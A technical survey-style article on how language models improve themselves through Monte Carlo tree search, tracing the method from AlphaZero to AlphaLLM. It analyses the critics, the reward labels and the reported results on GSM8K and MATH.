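# Self-improvement of language models by Monte Carlo tree search, and its dependence on reward signals

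## Tree search, language models and rewards

Self-improvement by Monte Carlo tree search trains a language model on its own best answers. A language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece, and it ordinarily writes one answer to a question. With tree search, it tries many partial answers and mainly continues those that a scoring rule rates as promising. Training then makes the model more likely to write the best answers the search found, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. The method comes from board games, where DeepMind's programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in 2017 by playing against themselves. AlphaLLM, which Tencent AI Lab published in 2024, is one of the systems that apply this method to text.

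Such a cycle improves whatever the score measures. In Go, the rules determine who has won, so the score matches the aim. Most questions people ask a language model have no such rule, so another program has to supply the score. How far self-improvement can go depends on where the score comes from and whether it stays reliable once a search optimizes for it.

### Writing an answer as a series of decisions

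A language model reads a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. It draws a token, appends it and starts over. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Each factor is a small decision, so researchers can use the terms of Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions. *Toward Self-Improvement of LLMs via Imagination, Searching, and Criticizing* (Tian, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced AlphaLLM, sets the problem up this way. The *state* is the prompt and whatever the model has written so far. A *step* is the piece of text that the search adds at one time, anything from a few tokens to several sentences. A *trajectory* is the sequence of steps that makes up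 a complete answer. The *policy* is the language model itself, which assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. The *reward* is the number that the loop is designed to maximise, and it may attach to single steps or only to the finished answer.

*When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey of the field by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), treats the task as planning with deterministic transitions, because adding a given step to a given text always produces the same longer text. There is no opponent, and only the text changes. The survey also notes that shorter steps allow finer guidance and feedback but make the tree larger by adding branches.

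The *value* of a partial answer is the expected reward if a given policy completes it. Suppose a problem asks for the total price of three notebooks at 4 euros each and two pens at 1.50 each, and the answer so far reads "The notebooks cost 12 euros." The model finishes this answer ten times, and each completion is called a *rollout*. If seven rollouts reach the correct total of 15 euros, and the reward is 1 for a right result and 0 for a wrong one, the estimated value of the partial answer is 0.7. A stronger model might finish the same answer correctly all ten times, so the value depends on both the text and the policy. Because training changes the policy, it makes old value estimates out of date.

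The simplest way to get an answer from a model is *greedy decoding*, in which the model answers once and picks the most likely token at each step. An early mistake stays in the text, and the rest of the answer builds on it. *Best-of-N* samples N finished answers and keeps the one that a critic scores highest. A critic is any learned model that scores partial or finished answers. If a model solves a certain problem in one attempt out of ten, the chance that 16 independent attempts contain at least one right answer is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. If they do, whether best-of-N returns a right answer depends entirely on the critic.

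### The four phases of Monte Carlo tree search

Best-of-N generates every answer from scratch, even if many of them begin with the same good opening. Tree search stores partial answers in a tree so that it can reuse them. The root is the prompt, each node is a state, and each branch is a step. The search repeatedly returns to the nodes that have led to good results.

Monte Carlo tree search grew out of computer Go. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, recounts how programmers in the 1990s and early 2000s judged a position by finishing the game many times with random moves and averaging the results. These programs needed no expert knowledge of good positions, which helped because nobody had found a fast formula for evaluating them in Go. They started the random games only from the moves directly available, which is roughly the board-game counterpart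 of best-of-N, and they played only passably. Rémi Coulom made the breakthrough in 2006 by putting the sampling inside a growing tree. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods* (Browne, Powley et al., 2012) describes the result as combining the precision of tree search with the generality of random sampling.

The search repeats four phases, which the review *Beyond Games* (2023) calls selection, expansion, evaluation and backpropagation. *Selection* starts at the root and picks one child after another until it reaches a node at the edge of the tree. *Expansion* adds one or more children there; for text, the policy writes a few candidate next steps. *Evaluation* estimates the value of a new child, either by rollouts to the end or by a learned estimate. Older descriptions call this phase simulation or playout, because rollouts were then the only method. *Backpropagation* carries the result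 back up to the root, adding one to the visit count of every node on the path and updating its average, so the next selection uses slightly better statistics.

Most of the intelligence sits in selection. A search that always takes the child with the best average may abandon a good step after one unlucky result, and a search that spreads its visits evenly wastes most of them. Statisticians study this dilemma as the problem of a gambler in front of several slot machines with unknown payouts. Plaat gives an example: one machine pays 10 dollars with probability 0.1, another pays 1,000 dollars with probability 0.002. After fifty tries the first has probably paid something and the second has probably not, yet a pull of the second is worth twice as much on average. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed the rule that tree search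 later adopted. In the form that *An Extensible and Modular Design and Implementation of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) gives, the search picks the child with the highest

mean value + C · √(2 ln N / n)

where N counts the visits to the parent, n counts the visits to the child, and C is a constant that the programmer sets. The first term favours children that have done well. The second is a bonus for children about which the search knows little. It shrinks as visits to the child accumulate, and it grows slowly while the visits go elsewhere, so that no child drops out for good. (Tian and colleagues print the division by n inside the logarithm. Read literally, that version would never shrink the bonus of a child that keeps receiving a fixed share of the visits.)

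With C = 1 and a parent with 12 visits, child A has a mean reward of 0.6 after 10 visits and scores 0.6 + √(2 ln 12 / 10) = 1.30. Child B has a mean of 0.5 after 2 visits and scores 0.5 + √(2 ln 12 / 2) = 2.08, so the search explores B. If B then earns a reward of 0, its mean falls to 0.33, but its score is still higher than A's. The search returns to A only after B earns three rewards of 0 in a row. With C = 0.1, the search would have chosen A first, by 0.67 to 0.66. C also has to suit the scale of the rewards. *Beyond Games* reports a theoretically best value for rewards between 0 and 1 and notes that other ranges may need a different value.

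When time runs out, a Go program normally plays the move with the most visits, not the one with the highest average. Plaat explains that a high average may come from a few lucky results, whereas a move collects many visits only if its average stays high under repeated testing. Such repeated testing is harder with text because searches are shorter. A search in Go typically runs for 1,000 to 10,000 cycles, while Wei and colleagues list 16 to 128 rollouts as typical for language models on mathematical problems. If a few dozen visits have to cover a whole tree, many of its averages are based on two or three results.

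### AlphaZero's loop

Tree search by itself improves a single decision, and the tree is then discarded. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), the AlphaGo Zero paper, describes a way to keep the benefit. The program uses one neural network which, given a position, produces a probability p for each move (the policy) and a number v that estimates who will win (the value). Training starts from random weights, without human games, and repeats the following steps.

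In every position the program runs a tree search of 1,600 cycles. The network guides it twice over. Its move probabilities enter the bonus term of the selection rule, so that plausible moves get visits first, and its value estimate replaces the random playouts in the evaluation phase. The search returns a new set of move probabilities, π, based on the visit counts, and the program draws its move from these. It plays both sides in this manner until the game is over. The rules then determine the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Finally, training adjusts the network's weights θ so as to reduce the quantity

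(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those produced by the search. The third only keeps the weights small. The adjusted network then guides the search in the next games, and the improved network makes that search stronger.

The loop depends on the gap between p and π. Search usually plays better than the raw network that guides it, so the paper calls search a "policy improvement operator". The network learns to imitate the search, and the search restarts from the better network. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, when the network just played its most likely move. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning three games out of four. Even without search, the network was within 90 points of the version of AlphaGo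 that beat the European champion in 2015. That version did use search, so the new network had learned a good deal of what search had found.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the loop to chess and shogi under the name AlphaZero, scoring a draw as 0. In a hundred games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28 and lost none, although it examined 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network had to pass a safeguard test before it started generating games: it had to beat the previous best network by a margin of 55%. AlphaZero skips this test and updates one network continually. It could have kept the test, since two versions of a Go program can always play each other.

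The game result z keeps the training loop tied to actual wins and losses. During a game, the network's own estimates guide nearly all of the search, and a network trained only on its own estimates could drift anywhere. But the rules of Go score the final position without using the network. (AlphaGo Zero made one exception, resigning when the search's estimate of its chances fell below a threshold.) If the network overrates a position, it loses games from there, and training on those losses corrects the estimate. The designers supplied a complete and exact definition of winning, but no knowledge of good play.

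### The argument for doing the same with text

The case for moving this loop from Go to language is seldom set out as an argument, but it has a simple form:

1. Search finds answers that score higher than the model's usual ones.
2. A higher score means a better answer, also among the answers that search selects.
3. Training on these answers improves the model.
4. All this holds again in the next round, with the improved model.

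The model keeps improving as long as the premises hold. Go provides good evidence for each of them. The Elo gap shows that search beats the raw network, and the rules define a win as better than a loss. The network's strength without search shows that training transfers the gain, and a learning curve that rose over millions of games shows that the gains accumulate over rounds. Text differs from Go in ways that affect each premise.

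The most visible difference between searching in Go and searching over text is branching. A Go position offers about 200 moves, and the rules list them all. AlphaGo Zero even added random noise at the root of its search so that every move had some chance of a visit. A search over text cannot list every possible step, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁸⁰ strings of forty tokens, more than the 10¹⁷⁰ positions that Plaat gives for the whole game of Go, and only convention limits the length of an answer. The search can therefore try only the few steps that the policy proposes. It will still find answers that score above the usual ones, almost by construction, since it generates many and keeps the best. But a step that the policy practically never writes does not enter the tree, so better selection cannot find it.

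Self-improvement also depends on a supply of problems. In Go, self-play generates endless new positions from a single starting one, the empty board. Because the opponent improves in step with the learner, the program gets a natural curriculum from easy to hard, as Plaat observes. A language model needs a prompt for every exercise. Good prompts with reliable solutions are scarce, so people have to write more or have a model generate them, and a set that was instructive in the first round may be too easy by the third. This makes it less certain that training will generalise and that further rounds will keep improving the model.

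The argument depends most on the premise about scores, and the comparison with Go supports this premise least, because text has no general rule for judging answers like the rule that decides who won a game. For some tasks, a program can come close to such a rule by comparing a result with a known answer, running a test suite or checking a formal proof. For others, the score comes from a critic trained on examples. The critic's scores may match the judgments of good judges on typical answers, but the premise would still be in doubt because search selects answers with extreme scores. An answer can get an extreme score because it is excellent or because the critic overrates it. This is why the premise refers specifically to the answers that search selects. Defining a good answer as one that scores high would make the premise true, but the argument would then show only that the model gets better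 at achieving high scores.

The survey by Wei and colleagues suggests that results so far depend on whether the final answer can be reliably checked. Where it can, as in mathematics and programming, studies routinely report that tree search gains 10 to 40% over greedy decoding. For open-ended writing without such a check, tree search adds little to strong simpler methods, and where the critic's scores correlate only weakly with correctness, more search can make answers worse. The 10 to 40% range is somewhat suspect because greedy decoding generates one answer while search generates dozens. According to the survey, published comparisons also confound model size, compute used for evaluation and other factors. Best-of-N with an equal compute budget would be a fairer baseline. The larger budget is less likely to explain the difference between tasks with and without a check, since search has that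 advantage in both.

These figures are for search at inference time, with the model's weights fixed. Wei and colleagues distinguish using a reward in search from using it in training, which matters for any loop that does both. A wrong score during search affects only the answer to the current problem, but a wrong score used to choose training data changes the policy, and therefore the steps it proposes for every later problem.

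## How AlphaLLM works and what it achieved

AlphaLLM uses the same critics to guide the search and to choose the answers on which the model trains. Tian and colleagues presented the system at NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference, and tested it on two collections of mathematics problems, each with about 7,500 training problems. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps. MATH contains high-school competition problems from seven subjects and is much harder. The policy for GSM8K was Llama-2-70b, a general language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. For MATH it was WizardMath-70B, a version of Llama-2-70b that its developers had already trained on 96,000 annotated examples.

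The loop needs three trained critics before it can start. To create their training data, Tian and colleagues had the policy answer every training problem 50 times and marked each attempt right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the known one. The value function estimates how likely a partial answer is to end in a correct result. The process reward model (PRM) evaluates the latest step, and the outcome reward model (ORM) evaluates a finished answer. The value function is a 13-billion-parameter model, because a larger one brought no improvement. The PRM and the ORM start as copies of the policy and produce their evaluations as text. The ORM is prompted to check the method, each calculation, the final answer, and whether the solution uses all the information in the question. That last criterion would count against a correct solution to a problem with a superfluous number. For MATH,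 the ORM can also call sympy, a Python library for algebra.

According to the abstract, the gains came "without additional annotations", which means none beyond these roughly 7,500 final answers per collection. Once the critics exist, their scores replace known answers.

### New problems from old ones

A round begins with new prompts. *MetaMath* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) had produced more training problems by rewriting existing ones, and Tian and colleagues use a similar method. They either reword a problem or hide one of its numbers, supply the answer and ask for the hidden number. In an AlphaLLM example of the second kind, Sandy's monthly phone bill is ten times her age, and in two years she will be three times as old as Kim, who is x years old now. The bill is given as 340, and the task is to find x.

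Both kinds of rewritten problem have known answers, because a rephrased problem keeps the original's answer and the answer to a reversed problem is the number removed from the original. Yu and colleagues kept a rephrased problem only if GPT-3.5-Turbo, the OpenAI model that wrote their data, reached the original's answer, and they discarded every generated solution with a wrong result. The model solved 76.3% of the rephrased problems and 80.7% of the originals, so most rephrasings probably preserved the meaning.

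AlphaLLM relies on the ORM to judge its new solutions, so in principle it can be used on prompts whose answers nobody knows. But a wrong solution can enter the training data whenever the ORM rates it as correct, even on problems where comparing it with a known answer would have caught the error. Tian and colleagues generated 6,400 prompts for the first round on GSM8K and 7,900 for the second. On MATH, they ran only one round, with 5,900 prompts, because they lacked computing power.

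### Growing the tree

For each new prompt, the system builds a search tree. It selects nodes by their mean value plus a bonus for rarely visited ones, as other tree searches do. The critics supply the values that are averaged.

Tian and colleagues call a step an *option*, a term from reinforcement learning for a sequence of actions that runs until a stopping rule ends it. On GSM8K, a step ends at the end of a line. Solutions to MATH problems contain many line breaks with little substance between them, so there a step ends at the first line break after a formula. Options therefore make a difference only on MATH, since on GSM8K they amount to searching line by line. In the phone-bill problem, one branch begins with a node that restates the conditions, and a child of that node calculates that Sandy is 34 now and will be 36 in two years.

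The number of children that a node receives depends on the value function. Tian and colleagues define the *importance* I of a node by the largest difference between its own value and that of any child. If importance is high, the next step can change the prospects a great deal, and it pays to try more alternatives. To turn this into a number, they consider how much a further child would differ in value from the children already present. Suppose the values of m children spread evenly over a range that has the parent's value in the middle. The range is then 2I wide, and neighbouring values are 2I/(m − 1) apart. A further child whose value falls between two of them is at most half that distance from the nearer one:

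distance to the nearest existing value ≤ I / (m − 1)

If this distance is to stay within a tolerance ε, the smallest sufficient number of children is

m = I/ε + 1

If a parent has value 0.5 and its children's values range from 0.2 to 0.8, its importance is 0.3. With a tolerance of 0.1, it needs four children, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, because any fifth child in that range would lie within 0.1 of one of them. If the children's values ranged only from 0.45 to 0.55, two children would be enough. Tian and colleagues also consider normally distributed values, for which the bound is roughly I/√(m ln m). This gives no simple formula for m, but a parent with greater importance still needs more children.

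These assumptions are convenient but not very realistic. A decisive mistake lowers the value of a partial answer towards 0, while sound steps keep it high, so values may form two clusters instead of spreading evenly. A new child's value may also fall outside the range. On a hard problem, the value function may rate the parent and all its first children as nearly hopeless. The importance is then close to zero, so the formula allows hardly any more children, even though the search needs to find a rare correct step.

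Fixed limits on the number of children per node reduce the problem, because the formula can only change the number within them. The root gets between 10 and 60 children, and the minimum rises to 40 on GSM8K and 20 on MATH in the larger searches. Nodes further down get 2 to 10 children on GSM8K and 3 to 10 on MATH.

Some of the sampled steps are nearly the same, so the search merges sufficiently similar ones to avoid exploring duplicates. This is the only part of the procedure that uses no critic. Tian and colleagues tried three measures of similarity: edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other), cosine similarity, and a chat model's judgment. Accuracy on GSM8K was between 86.3% and 87.0% in all variants, and highest with edit distance. Edit distance is crude for mathematics, because two lines that differ by one digit count as near-duplicates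 even if one is right and the other wrong, but the results show no sign that this reduced accuracy overall.

### Scoring a partial answer

To evaluate a new node, AlphaLLM completes the answer several times and scores the results with the ORM. Generating these rollouts with the 70-billion-parameter policy would be slow, so AlphaLLM uses a smaller mathematics model, Abel-7B-002, by Chern, Zou and colleagues (2023). In the phone-bill problem, one rollout continues from Sandy's future age of 36, sets up 36 = 3(x + 2) and finds that Kim is 10. Tian and colleagues use four rollouts per node. With one rollout, accuracy on GSM8K was 85.9%, no better than without the ORM. It rose to 86.5% with four rollouts and 86.7% with eight.

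Abel-7B-002, the small model AlphaLLM uses for rollouts, scores 80.4% on GSM8K and 29.5% on MATH by itself, according to Chern and colleagues. These scores are higher than those of AlphaLLM's trained 70-billion-parameter policies when they answer without search, so the policy's improvement may come from Abel's mathematical ability rather than its own. On GSM8K, Abel's ability seems to matter little. When Tian and colleagues used Llama-2-70b for the rollouts instead, accuracy went from 87.0% to 87.3% and the time from 16.8 to 38.1 seconds. They report no such test on MATH.

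The score of a partial answer s combines all three critics:

score(s) = β₁ · value(s) + β₂ · PRM(s) + β₃ · (average ORM score of the rollouts from s)

Tian and colleagues set all three weights to 1. Suppose that each critic's output lies between 0 and 1, and that one partial answer gets 0.7 from the value function, 0.9 from the PRM and 0.75 from the ORM (three of its four rollouts pass). Its score is the sum, 2.35. Another partial answer gets 0.8, 0.5 and 0.75, for a total of 2.05. The search favours the first, although the value function scored the second higher. Backpropagation then carries the score up the tree.

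Equal weights would make most sense if the critics were equally reliable, and the two that Tian and colleagues measured on the GSM8K test set are not:

| Measure | Value function | PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Recall | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Calibration error | 0.032 | 0.375 |

Precision is the share of items rated good that are good, and recall is the share of good items that the critic rates as good. The PRM misses few good steps but rates many bad ones as good. Calibration error is the average gap between a critic's confidence and how often the critic is right. If a critic assigns 95% confidence to a set of steps and only 57.5% of them are good, its calibration error is 0.375.

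An overconfident PRM misleads the search when it overrates some bad steps more than the good ones beside them. If it overrated every step by the same amount, the order of the steps would stay the same. The calibration error doesn't show which of these is happening. Tian and colleagues report no precision, recall or calibration error for the ORM, though its scores determine what the policy learns from.

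### From the tree to the training data

After the search, AlphaLLM takes from each tree the trajectory whose final node has the highest critic score. The ORM then scores these trajectories, and only those above a threshold enter the training set. AlphaLLM selects by score rather than by visit count, which a Go program would use to choose its move, so it is less protected against trajectories that a critic has overrated.

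Wei and colleagues count AlphaLLM and the later system rStar-Math among the foundational frameworks for self-improvement, and write that such systems produce "verified" reasoning data. That word is too strong for AlphaLLM, because the ORM that checks its synthetic data is a fine-tuned copy of the policy, helped on MATH by a calculation tool.

The round ends with ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts the policy's weights to make each token of the selected solutions more probable. Training makes up to three passes over the data and may stop earlier, depending on results on a held-out part of the data. AlphaLLM keeps a single trajectory per problem and discards the rest of the tree, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned from the visit counts of all the moves it had considered in a position. *Towards Self-Improvement of LLMs via MCTS* (2024) describes a follow-up, AlphaLLM-CPL, that also uses pairs of better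 and worse steps.

The new policy then starts the next round with the old critics, which Tian and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The value function still estimates how often the original policy would succeed. Whether a finished answer is right does not depend on which policy wrote it, but the ORM was trained only on the original policy's mistakes and may miss new ones. AlphaLLM has no equivalent of AlphaGo Zero's game results to correct its critics, however many rounds it runs.

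### What training added and what search added

In their introduction, Tian and colleagues put the GSM8K score at 57.8% before and 92.0% after, and the MATH score at 20.7% before and 51.0% after. They call this comparable to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Each pair of figures compares an untrained policy that answers once with a trained policy that searches. Two changes happen between them, and the paper's results allow a reader to separate the two:

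| | GSM8K, greedy decoding | GSM8K, with search | MATH, greedy decoding | MATH, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 57.8 | 88.9 | 20.7 | 48.7 |
| After the loop | 73.7 | 92.0 | 23.6 | 51.0 |

Without changing the policy's weights, search raises the GSM8K score by 31.1 points and the MATH score by 28.0. Training the policy in the self-improvement loop then adds 3.1 and 2.3 points. Counted in this order, search accounts for about nine tenths of the total gain. If training is counted first, it adds 15.9 points on GSM8K and search adds a further 18.3. The two gains therefore overlap, since search alone already provides much of the improvement that training brings. On MATH the order hardly matters, because training adds less than 3 points either way.

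The gain of 15.9 points on GSM8K under greedy decoding is the best evidence that the loop improves the model itself, but it should be compared with the gain from ordinary fine-tuning. Llama-2-70b was a raw pretrained model, and such models improve quickly with almost any suitable training. Fine-tuning on the 7,500 human-written solutions in GSM8K brought it to 69.3%. AlphaLLM scored 4.4 points higher using only final answers, not the written solutions, though it trained on about 14,300 problems. That is a real achievement, but a more modest one than the 15.9-point gain suggests. WizardMath, which had already been fine-tuned on mathematics, gained only 2.9 points on MATH. The difference fits the idea that part of the GSM8K gain came from teaching a raw model how to answer such questions, but MATH is also harder and had only one round of training.

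Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model, Llama-2-70b, with no tree search at any stage, and their MetaMath-70B reached 82.3% on GSM8K. They used far more training data, 395,000 examples with solutions written by GPT-3.5-Turbo and filtered by comparison with known answers. Because of this difference, the result is not evidence against search as a source of training data, but it does show that fine-tuning could take this model well past AlphaLLM's 73.7%. Tian and colleagues list the weak performance without search as a limitation.

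They also compared training data collected on GSM8K by tree search with data collected by re-ranking independently sampled answers. Both methods improved the policy, and the second round improved it further. Models trained on the tree search data did better than those trained on re-ranked answers. Two rounds are too few to tell where the improvement would level off.

Tian and colleagues gave no error bars for any of these figures because of the computation required; training a 70-billion-parameter model took 64 high-end graphics processors. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, which gives each score a standard error of about one point, so the rise from 88.9% to 92.0% is probably real. On MATH they tested only a subset of the 5,000 test problems. If the subset had 500 problems, a common size, the difference between two scores near 50% would have a standard error of about three points, or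 somewhat less if both systems answered the same questions. The rises from 48.7% to 51.0% and from 20.7% to 23.6% could then be due to chance. The second is especially doubtful because the ranking by Chern and colleagues lists WizardMath-70B at 22.7% on MATH before any self-improvement.

The comparison with GPT-4 also needs some care, because GPT-4's 92.0% on GSM8K and 42.5% on MATH are results for single answers, whereas AlphaLLM explored hundreds of nodes per problem, guided by critics trained on problems from the same collections. When GPT-4 could write and run programs, it scored 94.2% and 51.8%. For MATH, this is the closer comparison, since AlphaLLM's ORM had a calculation tool. Both collections have since become too easy for newer models. NVIDIA's *Training Math Reasoning Model with Reinforcement Learning* lists a model with a tenth of Llama-2-70b's parameters at 69.0% on AIME 2024,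 a harder mathematics competition.

### Where the search gets its accuracy

Most of AlphaLLM's accuracy comes from search, but not necessarily from using a tree. Tian and colleagues tested simpler methods with the same untrained policy. They measured search size in nodes, which they call rollouts, and converted independent samples into nodes by counting their steps.

| Method | GSM8K nodes | GSM8K accuracy | MATH nodes | MATH accuracy |
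|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 4.6 | 57.8 | 9.9 | 20.7 |
| Majority vote, 50 answers | 229 | 75.4 | 499 | 28.8 |
| Re-ranking by the ORM, 10 answers | 46 | 80.8 | 99 | 34.1 |
| Re-ranking by the ORM, 50 answers | 229 | 87.7 | 499 | 42.0 |
| Tree search, smaller | 55 | 87.0 | 223 | 45.4 |
| Tree search, larger | 230 | 88.9 | 341 | 48.7 |

Re-ranking is best-of-N with the ORM as the critic. On GSM8K, best-of-50 gains 29.9 points over greedy decoding, and the full tree search gains 31.1. The 1.2-point difference, measured at an equal number of nodes, is about the size of the statistical error. The critic's effect is much clearer, because letting the ORM choose among 50 answers scores 12.3 points more than a majority vote over 50, which needs no critic.

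Tree search has a clearer advantage when the search is small or the problems are hard. With 55 nodes, it nearly matches best-of-50 on GSM8K. On MATH, the larger search beats best-of-50 by 6.7 points with about two thirds of the nodes. This makes sense because a long solution has more places to go wrong, and tree search can return to the last good step.

Node counts understate the computation used by the tree search, however, because they leave out the fast rollouts. At four rollouts per node, a tree of 55 nodes involves about 220 completed answers, and the ORM has to score each one. Best-of-50 requires only 50 scores. Generating the rollouts takes little compute because a small model writes them, but the ORM for GSM8K is as large as the policy. A comparison by total computation might show a smaller advantage for the tree search, or none on GSM8K.

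Tian and colleagues also built up their search on GSM8K one component at a time:

| Version of the search | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Value function only, fixed number of children | 79.5 |
| With adaptive branching | 84.9 |
| With the PRM | 85.9 |
| With the ORM on fast rollouts | 86.5 |
| With merging of similar steps | 87.0 |
| With a larger tree | 88.9 |

Adaptive branching brings by far the largest gain, 5.4 points, although the theory behind it has weaknesses. The next three additions bring 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5 points, none of which can be distinguished from chance on 1,319 problems. In Tian and colleagues' own figures, the PRM contributes more than the ORM, although they call the ORM's contribution more significant.

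The small gain from the ORM looks odd given its success in re-ranking. The likely explanation is that all three critics were trained on the same marked attempts, so the value function and the PRM already provide most of the ORM's information before it is added. Adding the critics in a different order would change the gain the table shows for each. The overlap also means that the critics are not independent checks. If the marked attempts made one critic less accurate, for example by including wrong reasoning that happened to end in the right number, they probably affected the others too.

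On MATH, the quality of the ORM matters far more. When Tian and colleagues replaced options with line-by-line search, accuracy fell from 45.4% to 44.1%, and the average tree grew from 148 nodes to 198. (Their comparison of search methods lists 223 nodes for the same 45.4%, and they do not explain the discrepancy.) When they also removed the ORM's calculation tool, sympy, accuracy fell another 5.3 points to 38.8%, about four times the drop from removing options. Without sympy, the ORM has to check algebra by reading it, and the ORM is a fine-tuned copy of a policy that solves about one in five of these problems.

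Tian and colleagues consider AlphaLLM applicable to a wide range of tasks, but they tested it only on mathematics, where right and wrong are easy to define. They list this as a limitation. The marks used to train the critics and the tool that improved the ORM on MATH both depend on the choice of mathematics.

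## What a critic estimates and how it is trained

AlphaLLM adds up the scores of a value function, a PRM and an ORM, although each of the three should estimate something different. Much of the literature blurs these differences by calling everything a "reward". In the systems that Wei and colleagues survey, a node's score may stand for the chance of reaching a correct solution or for the merit of one step. These two quantities differ even in ordinary examples, and a critic can learn to estimate only what its training labels measure.

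### Four quantities

Take a problem x with a known result, a partial answer s and a possible next step a. The simplest quantity is the quality of a finished answer y:

R(y) = 1 if the result of y matches the known result, otherwise 0

An outcome reward model (ORM) estimates R, which depends only on whether the final result is correct. A stricter definition of R would also require every step to be correct. The difference matters because models often reach correct results through faulty reasoning.

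Value, as before, is the average quality of the answers that the policy π makes of a partial answer:

V(s) = E[R(y)], where π writes y from s onwards

Viability concerns only whether success is still possible:

W(s) = 1 if at least one continuation of s has R(y) = 1, otherwise 0

Unlike a chess position, a partial text is rarely beyond repair, because almost any partial answer can continue with "That was wrong, let me start again". The literal definition of viability therefore makes nearly every prefix viable. A more useful definition counts only continuations that the policy has a realistic chance of writing, which means V(s) must be above some small threshold. Search needs viable prefixes, and *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) analyses how taking the highest of several noisy scores can select a non-viable prefix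 even when viable ones are available.

The last quantity is the correctness of a single step:

C(a) = 1 if a is valid given x and the steps before it, otherwise 0

Neither the policy nor the rest of the answer appears in this definition.

In the earlier problem of the three notebooks and two pens, suppose the model writes "The notebooks cost 3 × 4 = 11 euros." Six of eight rollouts from there recalculate the cost of the notebooks and reach the correct answer of 15 euros, while the other two keep the error and answer 14. Now suppose the same model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are not divisible by 3, 5 or 7. It writes "There are 333 multiples of 3, 200 of 5 and 142 of 7", which is true and useful. But it still has to correct for numbers it has counted more than once, and only one of eight rollouts reaches the correct answer, 457.

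| Quantity | Wrong step about notebooks | Correct step about multiples |
|---|---|---|
| Value, estimated from rollouts | 6/8 = 0.75 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| Viability | 1 | 1 |
| Correctness of the step | 0 | 1 |
| Quality of the finished answers | 1 for six, 0 for two | 1 for one, 0 for seven |

The wrong step has six times the value of the correct one. A search never compares steps from different problems, but within one tree, a branch with a sound but difficult method can likewise have a lower value than a branch with a mistake that the model usually corrects.

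What a critic should estimate depends on how it is used. Value suits a search that needs a correct answer from this particular model. It is riskier for training, because an answer that contains "3 × 4 = 11" but still ends in the correct answer, 15, has R = 1, and fine-tuning on it makes the false line more probable. Value also depends on the policy, so the step about multiples may go from one success in eight to seven in eight after training, even though the step is no more correct than before.

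Some researchers try to judge whether a step is correct by the change in value across it, V(s + a) − V(s). *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) classifies steps by this change in score. This helps with the step about multiples, because if one rollout in eight succeeded before the step too, the difference is zero and the step is not blamed for the low value. It helps less with the notebooks. If the value was 7/8 before the slip, the drop is only 1/8, which is too small to distinguish from chance with eight rollouts.

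### Labels from people and from rollouts

The direct way to label correctness is to have people read every step. The best-known collection of such labels is PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023. Its annotators marked steps in GPT-4's solutions as good, neutral or bad, and the labels stop at the first wrong step. This work is slow: *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 500 hours of human labour for a benchmark of 1,860 steps from olympiad-level solutions, or about 16 minutes per step.

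Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with rollouts. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A model called the completer finishes the answer N times from the step, and a program compares each result with the known one. This gives two kinds of label:

soft label = (number of correct rollouts) / N

hard label = 1 if at least one rollout is correct, otherwise 0

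The soft label estimates value when the completer is the policy. The hard label is a rough test of viability. Neither label measures whether the step is correct. For example, the false line about notebooks gets a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of 1. Critics trained on these labels are still called process reward models.

With N = 8, which Wang and colleagues and several later groups used, the soft label is also imprecise. If the true success rate is p, its standard error is

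√(p(1 − p) / N)

or 0.18 for p = 0.5. Six successes in eight are compatible with any true rate from about 0.35 to 0.97 at the usual 95% level, and one success in eight with anything from nearly 0 to 0.53. These ranges overlap, so even the two steps in the table might have the same value. Halving the error takes 32 rollouts per step. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) therefore varies the number between 6 and 32 instead of fixing it. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains a critic to output an estimate of its own reliability along with each score, and marks uncertain steps down.

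Hard labels can be wrong in two ways. If rollouts from the step about multiples succeed one time in eight on average, there is a (7/8)⁸, or 34%, chance that all eight fail and the correct step gets the label 0. If the completer recovers from a serious mistake only one time in twenty, there is a 1 − 0.95⁸, also 34%, chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds and the mistake gets the label 1. More rollouts make the first kind of error less likely and the second more likely. With 64 rollouts, the mistake has a 96% chance of getting the label 1.

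This probably explains an odd result in *Math-Shepherd*. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps from GSM8K by hand and found that hard labels matched the human labels 86% of the time with N = 4 rollouts, but less often with more. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels as N increased. GSM8K is also the easy case, since a capable completer seldom fails on it after a correct step.

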